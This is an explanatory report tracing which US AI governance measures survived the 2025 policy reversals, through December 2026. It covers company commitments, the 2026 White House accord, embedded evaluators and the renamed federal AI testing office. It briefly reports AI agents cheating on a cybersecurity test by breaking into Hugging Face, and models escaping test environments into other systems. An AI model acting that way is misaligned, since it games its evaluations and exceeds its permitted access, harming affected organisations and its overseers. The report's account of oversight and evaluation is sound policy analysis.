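# Which AI Governance Measures Survived the 2025 US Policy Reversals

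## What the United States reversed in 2025, and what counts as surviving

AI governance is the laws, government orders, company promises and public institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments and companies set up most US measures aimed at the most capable AI systems between 2022 and January 2025, largely under President Joe Biden and largely without a new law from Congress. On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump succeeded Biden and began to undo, rename or rewrite them. Some ended that same day. Others still operate in December 2026, a few with new names or aims. Several are still changing, so each status needs a date, and the latest used here is 4 December 2026.

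On 19 January 2025, the last full day of Biden's term, eight groups of measures were in place. The largest AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The Commerce Department ran the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body set up in 2023. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, required a government licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS had also just published the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip licensing to much of the world. Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, was the basis for a reporting duty for developers of very large models and for rules on the government's own use of AI. Several states had passed AI laws. Abroad, an international panel of scientists was finishing an assessment of AI's risks, and the US institute belonged to a network of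 similar bodies in other countries.

### The reversal, January to July 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a written instruction to federal agencies, on 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It opens with eight principles: safe and secure systems, innovation and competition, support for workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, careful use of AI inside government, and American leadership abroad. It then gives agencies tasks with deadlines. Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, 270 days to write guidelines for adversarial testing of powerful models. He told the Energy Department to build tools for checking whether a model's outputs could pose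 nuclear, chemical or biological threats. He also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models.

The 270 days ran out in July 2024, well before Biden left office. The timing matters because revoking an order withdraws only the instruction, but a guideline NIST has already published or a rule a department has already made remains in place until someone withdraws that too.

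On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, through Executive Order 14148, published as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). By Trump's later count, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Order 14148 cancelled 78 presidential orders and memoranda. The AI order is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump gave diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and burdens on business as his reasons, and did not mention AI. Congress had no part in the revocation, which Trump reported to the Speaker of the House eight weeks later, on 17 March, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

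Trump gave his reasons on 23 January in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order set a new policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for it. In the meantime, they had to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Order 14110 and identify any that conflicted with or hindered the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those items, and grant every available exemption until they had finished. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise, rather than repeal, its two memoranda on federal use and purchase of AI.

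Trump let agencies act only "consistent with applicable law", and section 6 left intact any authority that Congress had granted to a department. Both provisions are boilerplate that also appears in Order 14148, but they meant that a measure with its own basis in statute would not end merely because Order 14110 had been revoked.

(The two January orders are easy to confuse. Trump himself credited the second with the revocation when he issued his December 2025 order against state AI laws, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The official note to the US Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives the first.)

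Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's new position to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which had been the title of an earlier summit in the series (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He argued that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would favour growth that creates jobs. The Spectator drew its headline from his line against "hand-wringing about safety". He also said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quoted this qualification, which most coverage omitted.

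The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI, which China signed. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries on the day, while the Associated Press (2025) reported more than 60. Britain also declined, but a British spokesman quoted by Newsday (2025) denied that this had anything to do with Washington; his government thought the text did not address national security well enough. Neither the speech nor the refusal to sign changed any American law. They mainly affected international measures, which depend on governments choosing to take part.

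### What the Action Plan kept

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, one day past the 180-day deadline. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. In *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), the law firm Akin counted over 100 directives to federal agencies, which officials expected to carry out within six to twelve months. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on ideological neutrality in the language models the government buys, faster data centre construction, and exports of American AI.

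Much of the Plan is deregulation, in line with the January order. The full text, archived online as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk management framework. It also calls for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations from the Biden years. Under the Plan, agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funding, although states may still pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The Plan has no counterpart to the 2023 equity principle.

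The safety and security work is another matter, and there the White House kept a good deal and in places asked for more:

- The US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would test leading models for national-security risks together with the companies that build them.
- The Defense Department's research agency would start a programme on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output), on control, and on resistance to attack.
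- NIST and CAISI would publish guidance for agencies on running their own evaluations, and CAISI would hold meetings on the subject at least twice a year.
- The Commerce Department would step up enforcement of chip export controls, explore checks on where chips physically are, and write new controls on components of chip-making machines.
- Research institutions with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement in place of voluntary attestation.

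The subjects on this list are familiar from Order 14110, but the reasons for addressing them have narrowed. Biden's order named three dangers in powerful models: help for non-experts in making weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. The Plan's national-security chapter covers weapons, cyberattacks and security flaws. The Plan discusses control elsewhere, as a research problem that the military needs to solve before it can rely on AI.

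The means have changed too. In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, lawyers at Steptoe observed that most of the safety items were guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations, with no binding rules, though they expected some on national-security grounds. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more AI oversight, described many of the provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. Both readings can be right. The Plan is good evidence of the aims the administration was willing to endorse in July 2025, but weak evidence that any particular programme would continue, because it placed no obligations on companies and did not itself provide funding.

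### Four legal forms, and who can end each

How easily a measure ends depends in part on its legal form. A company promise is the easiest to end because the company can abandon it at any time without a vote, a hearing or even an announcement.

A president can end an executive order with one signature, as item (ggg) showed, but an order that no one revokes stays in force. Biden signed Executive Order 14141, on building data centres and power supply for AI, six days before he left office. Trump did not include it in the list of orders he revoked on 20 January, so it remained in force until 23 July 2025, when he replaced it with his own order on data centres.

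Agencies write rules under powers that Congress has given them. To repeal a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a new rule, and a court can throw out a repeal it finds arbitrary. Rules touching military or foreign affairs can skip the comment stage, so BIS can tighten or loosen export controls quickly. An agency can also leave a rule on the books and announce that it will not enforce it.

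A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. Passing or repealing a federal statute takes both chambers of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 if every member votes. A state legislature can repeal its own statutes, and Congress can pass a federal law that displaces them, which is called preemption. Courts can strike down statutes, rules and orders.

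When lawyers say a measure has "a basis in statute", they often mean either statutory authority, a law that lets the executive act, or a statutory mandate, a law that requires it to act. BIS controls chip exports under statutory authority, so the administration could agree in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lawmakers want to attach several bills to the yearly defence law, including the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which Lau and colleagues say would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If Congress enacts it, a later Commerce Secretary could not license those sales, even if the president wanted them.

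### What "survived" can mean

Whether a measure survived depends on four questions, which can have different answers: whether it is legally in force, whether anyone carries it out, whether it keeps its original purpose, and whether it still binds anyone. Legal force doesn't apply to voluntary promises, so the test for them is whether the company still stands by the promise and acts on it.

Six outcomes follow from the answers. The table gives the typical pattern for each, and real cases fit it more or less well.

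| Outcome | Meaning | In force? | Operates? | Same purpose? | Binds anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | In force as before | Yes | Yes | Yes | As before |
| Weakened | In force with less reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer people, or to less |
| Repurposed | Same body or instrument, new aims | Yes | Yes | No | Varies |
| Replaced | Another instrument has succeeded it | No | Through the successor | Depends on the successor | Those the successor covers |
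| Dormant | On the books but not enforced | Yes | No | On paper | On paper |
| Dropped | Ended | No | No | No | No one |

Under these definitions, Order 14110 itself counts as dropped, because Order 14179 set a new policy but did not replace the duties that Order 14110 had imposed. Order 14141 counts as replaced.

A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a state requires every hospital that uses diagnostic software to report the software's errors to a state office each year. A new governor keeps the rule but dismisses the office's clerks. Hospitals must still file by law, but nobody reads the reports or follows up with hospitals that don't file. A year later, the governor rehires one clerk to pick flattering figures from the reports for a brochure about the state's medical technology firms. The office is working again, but its work does not make patients safer. An observer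 would call the rule dormant in December of the first year and repurposed a year later.

For the same reason, this report judges each of the eight groups at two dates, December 2025 and December 2026. Some changed in between. The US institute was renamed again in 2026. After the H200 decision, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to close a gap that had let Chinese developers rent restricted computing power in data centres abroad. The bills that would go further were still pending on 4 December.

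## Companies' voluntary safety commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023, three months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments did not depend on the order, so they outlasted Trump's revocation of it.

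### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments:

1. Red-team new models (attack them on purpose to find their flaws), using both staff and outside experts. The tests should cover help with weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-copying and societal harms such as bias.
2. Work towards sharing information about dangers, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments.
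3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that users can recognise them.
6. Publish a report on each major new model, covering its abilities, limits and test results.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
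8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support training and public education.

Commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others already released. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but nobody was assigned to check compliance in the meantime. On the day they were announced, Fortune (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without naming who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations.

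Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, this time to the British and South Korean governments. Nine of them had already signed the White House list. The other seven were xAI and companies based in China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists all eight subjects of the White House commitments as current best practice. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France.

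A framework had to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk that the company would treat as intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The 2023 list contained no such promise. Companies could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly.

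The Seoul commitments had no enforcement mechanism either. When Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". The same article cited a Politico report that three of four leading developers had yet to give Britain's testing institute the early access to models they had agreed to six months before.

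### How far companies had kept the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the companies' conduct. It scores all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no items, taken from the wording of the eight 2023 commitments, using documents the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the four researchers separately scored every item for every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

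The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

Watermarking scored best, at 92%, but half the companies passed by default because they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84%. Security for model weights scored worst. Wang and colleagues give its average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another because they list Palantir at zero in their text and at 100% in their chart. Either way, most signatories had published nothing to show that they protected their weights.

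Companies' average score on red-teaming, the commitment that matters most for safety, was only 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every listed risk. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

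A low score may mean that a company did not act, or that it acted but published nothing. Apart from the sixth commitment, on public reports, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and they have good reason to keep the details of their security private. High scores also need careful reading, because Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Published documents also cannot show what a company would have done without the commitments. The scores end three weeks before Trump took office, so they measure the starting point and not the effect of the reversal.

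### Safety frameworks after January 2025

In Seoul, AI companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. At that summit, Vice President Vance told other governments that he had not come to talk about AI safety, but companies published frameworks anyway. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, included 11 frameworks by March 2025 and 12 by December, after Nvidia's was added.

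Four companies had joined the original 16 signatories by then, and 12 of the 20 had done what they promised. METR found no framework from 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

The frameworks also varied in content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the 12 frameworks set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development. The Seoul commitments had called for all three, but Cohere's framework had none of them.

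Companies kept publishing safety frameworks partly because state and foreign governments had begun to require them. California and New York passed laws, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers similar ground. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, linked that year's fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines. It also judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions.

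#### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic had published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability level, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrew its safeguards.

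Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the requirement to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding safeguards in the second category. In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts would review the reports in certain circumstances.

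Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Current models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so the government action that Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt had not come. Third, one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

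Only the second of these reasons, and perhaps the competition, has much to do with federal policy. Dangerous abilities would have been hard to measure under any president. The episode is therefore partial evidence that the federal reversal weakened companies' commitments, and it comes from a company with an interest in how outsiders explain its decision.

Critics replied that the commitment to pause was the part that mattered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models whenever its own arguments satisfied it. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse one of the changes. An Anthropic insider defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the commitment had never been as firm as people thought. The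 company could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

That answer is fair as a matter of drafting, but it implies that such promises have limited value. Anthropic's own account also contains the best argument against the change. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it needed them before it could release certain models. It is unclear whether a nonbinding roadmap will exert the same pressure. Anthropic has kept revising the policy since then, and METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 as current in November 2026.

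When Anthropic changed its approach, it published the change and the reasons, as the Seoul commitments required. But it moved away from the strongest promise in the Seoul text, which was to stop if it could not keep risks below its thresholds.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The administration returned to voluntary company commitments after a summer of AI security incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic's Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia,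 Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

The accord is one page long. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems
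- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards. The accord creates no legal duty, but it leaves open whether "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It names no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, notes that Trump himself called the approach "self-policing".

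Set against the 2023 list, the accord is much narrower, though stricter about oversight inside each company.

| 2023 commitment | Closest term in the 2026 accord | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and external red-teaming | Monitoring during training and use, with outside checks on whether controls work; societal harms left out | Partly |
| Information sharing with companies and governments | Company meetings on standards and best practices | Partly |
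| Security for model weights | None | No |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | An outside auditor or evaluator, but no rewards | Partly |
| Marking AI-generated content | None | No |
| Public reports on new models | None; auditors report to a board committee | No |
| Research on bias, privacy and other societal risks | None | No |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | None | No |
| *No equivalent* | Internal checking team and board committee | New in 2026 |

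Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the 2023 commitments and the accord, while xAI signed only the accord. Eleven of the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, did not sign the accord.

Little is known about monitoring since the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described arrangements with outside evaluators as part of meeting it, but much less is known about the other four companies. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by early February 2027.

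### Evaluators inside the companies

Those arrangements grew out of a more demanding pledge made before the accord. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training, question staff and investigate incidents, while ordinary evaluators test a finished model.

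The difficulties concerned money and control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's first choice as evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic would pay for the work itself, though it said pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

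Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to two people familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

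Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to the original pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. It added that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

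Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the September pledge. If he is right, the accord has given OpenAI an easier standard than the one it set itself two months earlier.

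The agreements also followed a dispute over contact with evaluators. OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC, in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), or said publicly, that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

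### Kept, weakened or replaced

As far as outsiders could tell, companies were still keeping their 2023 commitments in December 2025. Trump had not cancelled the commitments, and the leading signatories were still publishing safety frameworks. But there is little evidence about companies' conduct in 2025, because the Wang scores end in 2024.

As of December 2026, the 2023 commitments are better described as weakened than replaced. The accord omits five of their eight subjects, and most of the original signatories never signed it. Those that did sign accepted its controls in addition to any other precautions, so their older promises stand. But the White House no longer asks companies about watermarks, bias or the security of model weights, and it never set up a way to check the 2023 promises that could have outlasted its interest in them. Outside testing is the exception, because METR's position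 inside Anthropic goes further than anything the 2023 text required, although it depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

The Seoul commitments weakened more clearly. By December 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework for managing severe risks. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had published the first such framework, dropped its promise to pause AI development if its safety measures were inadequate.

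## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

A small office in the US Commerce Department has tested AI models for the government under three names. The department set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always been part of NIST, the department's measurement agency. Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026, so the executive branch could rename and redirect it without a vote.

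### The institute under Biden

The department announced the institute at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, and the initial budget was $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference.

No law required developers to give the institute access to their models, so it depended on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It and its British counterpart then evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first joint test by the two governments.

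Trump's revocation of Order 14110 did not close the institute, but its future was uncertain for months. It did not take part in the Paris summit of February 2025. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on an early draft of a press release that gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. The following week, Lutnick announced a different name that left out the word "safety".

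### A new mission statement, June 2025

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a break with the past. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". However, the institute had no power to regulate, so it had never limited them. Lutnick had described the office in milder terms at an awards ceremony a few days earlier, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He suggested that companies would want somewhere to learn whether "this is a safe model" and that the government would not regulate it.

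The original institute's aim was to lead American work on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. The 2025 statement gave CAISI six tasks:

- write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security
- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and track the use of foreign systems and the state of international competition
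- look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- work on evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and secure American dominance of international standards.

The tasks on foreign systems, competition and foreign regulation gave the office a role in international rivalry that "safety and trust" had not suggested. Under the statement, evaluators were also to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement omitted the third danger in Biden's order, models that evade human control through deception, but staff could still study related problems. The office's research blog has since covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

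Much of the daily work continued. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan and industry support. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish the office in law, said in January 2026 that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The June 2025 changes therefore repurposed the office, but less thoroughly than Lutnick implied, and its status was the same in December 2025.

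Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when its government rebranded its AI Safety Institute, also founded in 2023, as the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government said the institute would focus on serious security risks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its public release. The developer voluntarily signs an agreement with the office and gives its evaluators access to the unreleased model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. If evaluators had only the safeguarded version and it refused to help with a cyberattack, they would learn only that the safeguards had worked on that request. Testing a version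 without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model.

Evaluators from other parts of government may take part. Others give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that the office convenes from several agencies. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, although the office's mission statement gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations. Testing can continue after release.

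NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates what the office's evaluators measure. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download. The office tested it after release and finished on 8 July. The assessment put the model's general abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The model appeared harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but that offers limited protection, since anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can remove the safeguards.

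Test results under an agreement go first to the developer, which may use them to fix problems, and to government agencies that want to understand what the models can do. The office has also published some assessments. Neither the company nor any agency has to act on a result. The agreements are voluntary, as are the improvements NIST hopes for, and no statute makes a bad result a reason to delay a release. Other parts of government have binding powers, such as the Commerce Department's export controls, but they need not consult the office before using them or follow its advice.

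On 5 May 2026 the office announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, so five of the leading American developers were now working with it. NIST also said that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. That is a lot for a small staff, but NIST did not say how many of the tests took place before release or how often they led a developer to change a model. The figure is therefore better evidence of the office's activity and access than of its effect.

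The office had gained a second, less visible role in March. Under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, it would help agencies assess AI tools on a shared platform called USAi. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) lists measures of security and reliability, guidelines for assessing tools before agencies deploy them, and ways to check their performance afterwards.

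### Directors and publications in 2026

In April 2026 the White House forced out the office's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted two months earlier for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic, while other accounts describe the feud as only part of the reason or say that some officials believed it was the reason. Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

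The White House also limited what the office could publish. In early June Trump signed an executive order that sought early government access to new AI models. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times, said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told the office to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out the order. White House officials also had it take down the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work the office was already doing. The office continued testing models internally.

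The renamed office published some work after the order, so later news reports that it had "stopped publishing" were slightly overstated. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on 17 July, about six weeks after the order. A mid-November list of NIST news includes the office's guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a joint exercise with the British institute. But GLM-5.2 was a Chinese model that was already public, and the guidance did not report results for any particular model. The public could not learn from either document how dangerous the newest American models were. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

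The office also had little influence over the most important decisions of the summer. In June, SAN reported, the Commerce Department made Anthropic stop offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, to foreign users. The administration also delayed and then approved the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the office appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the order, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's technical abilities. But the decision resulted from a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Transformer concluded that the office had been "sidelined", though it was not under threat. Its staff still included some of the strongest technical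 experts in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on alignment at OpenAI.

Transformer adds that the safety documents published with GPT-5.6 and with Anthropic's two models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American office. This doesn't establish that the American office found nothing, since it could have reported its findings privately and the administration had just told it to stop publishing assessments.

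### "Super Intelligence" and the White House

The third name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026. Under the order, the executive branch would use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" as far as the law permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the order gave the new term the existing legal definition of AI and asked officials to develop a possible new definition within 60 days, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

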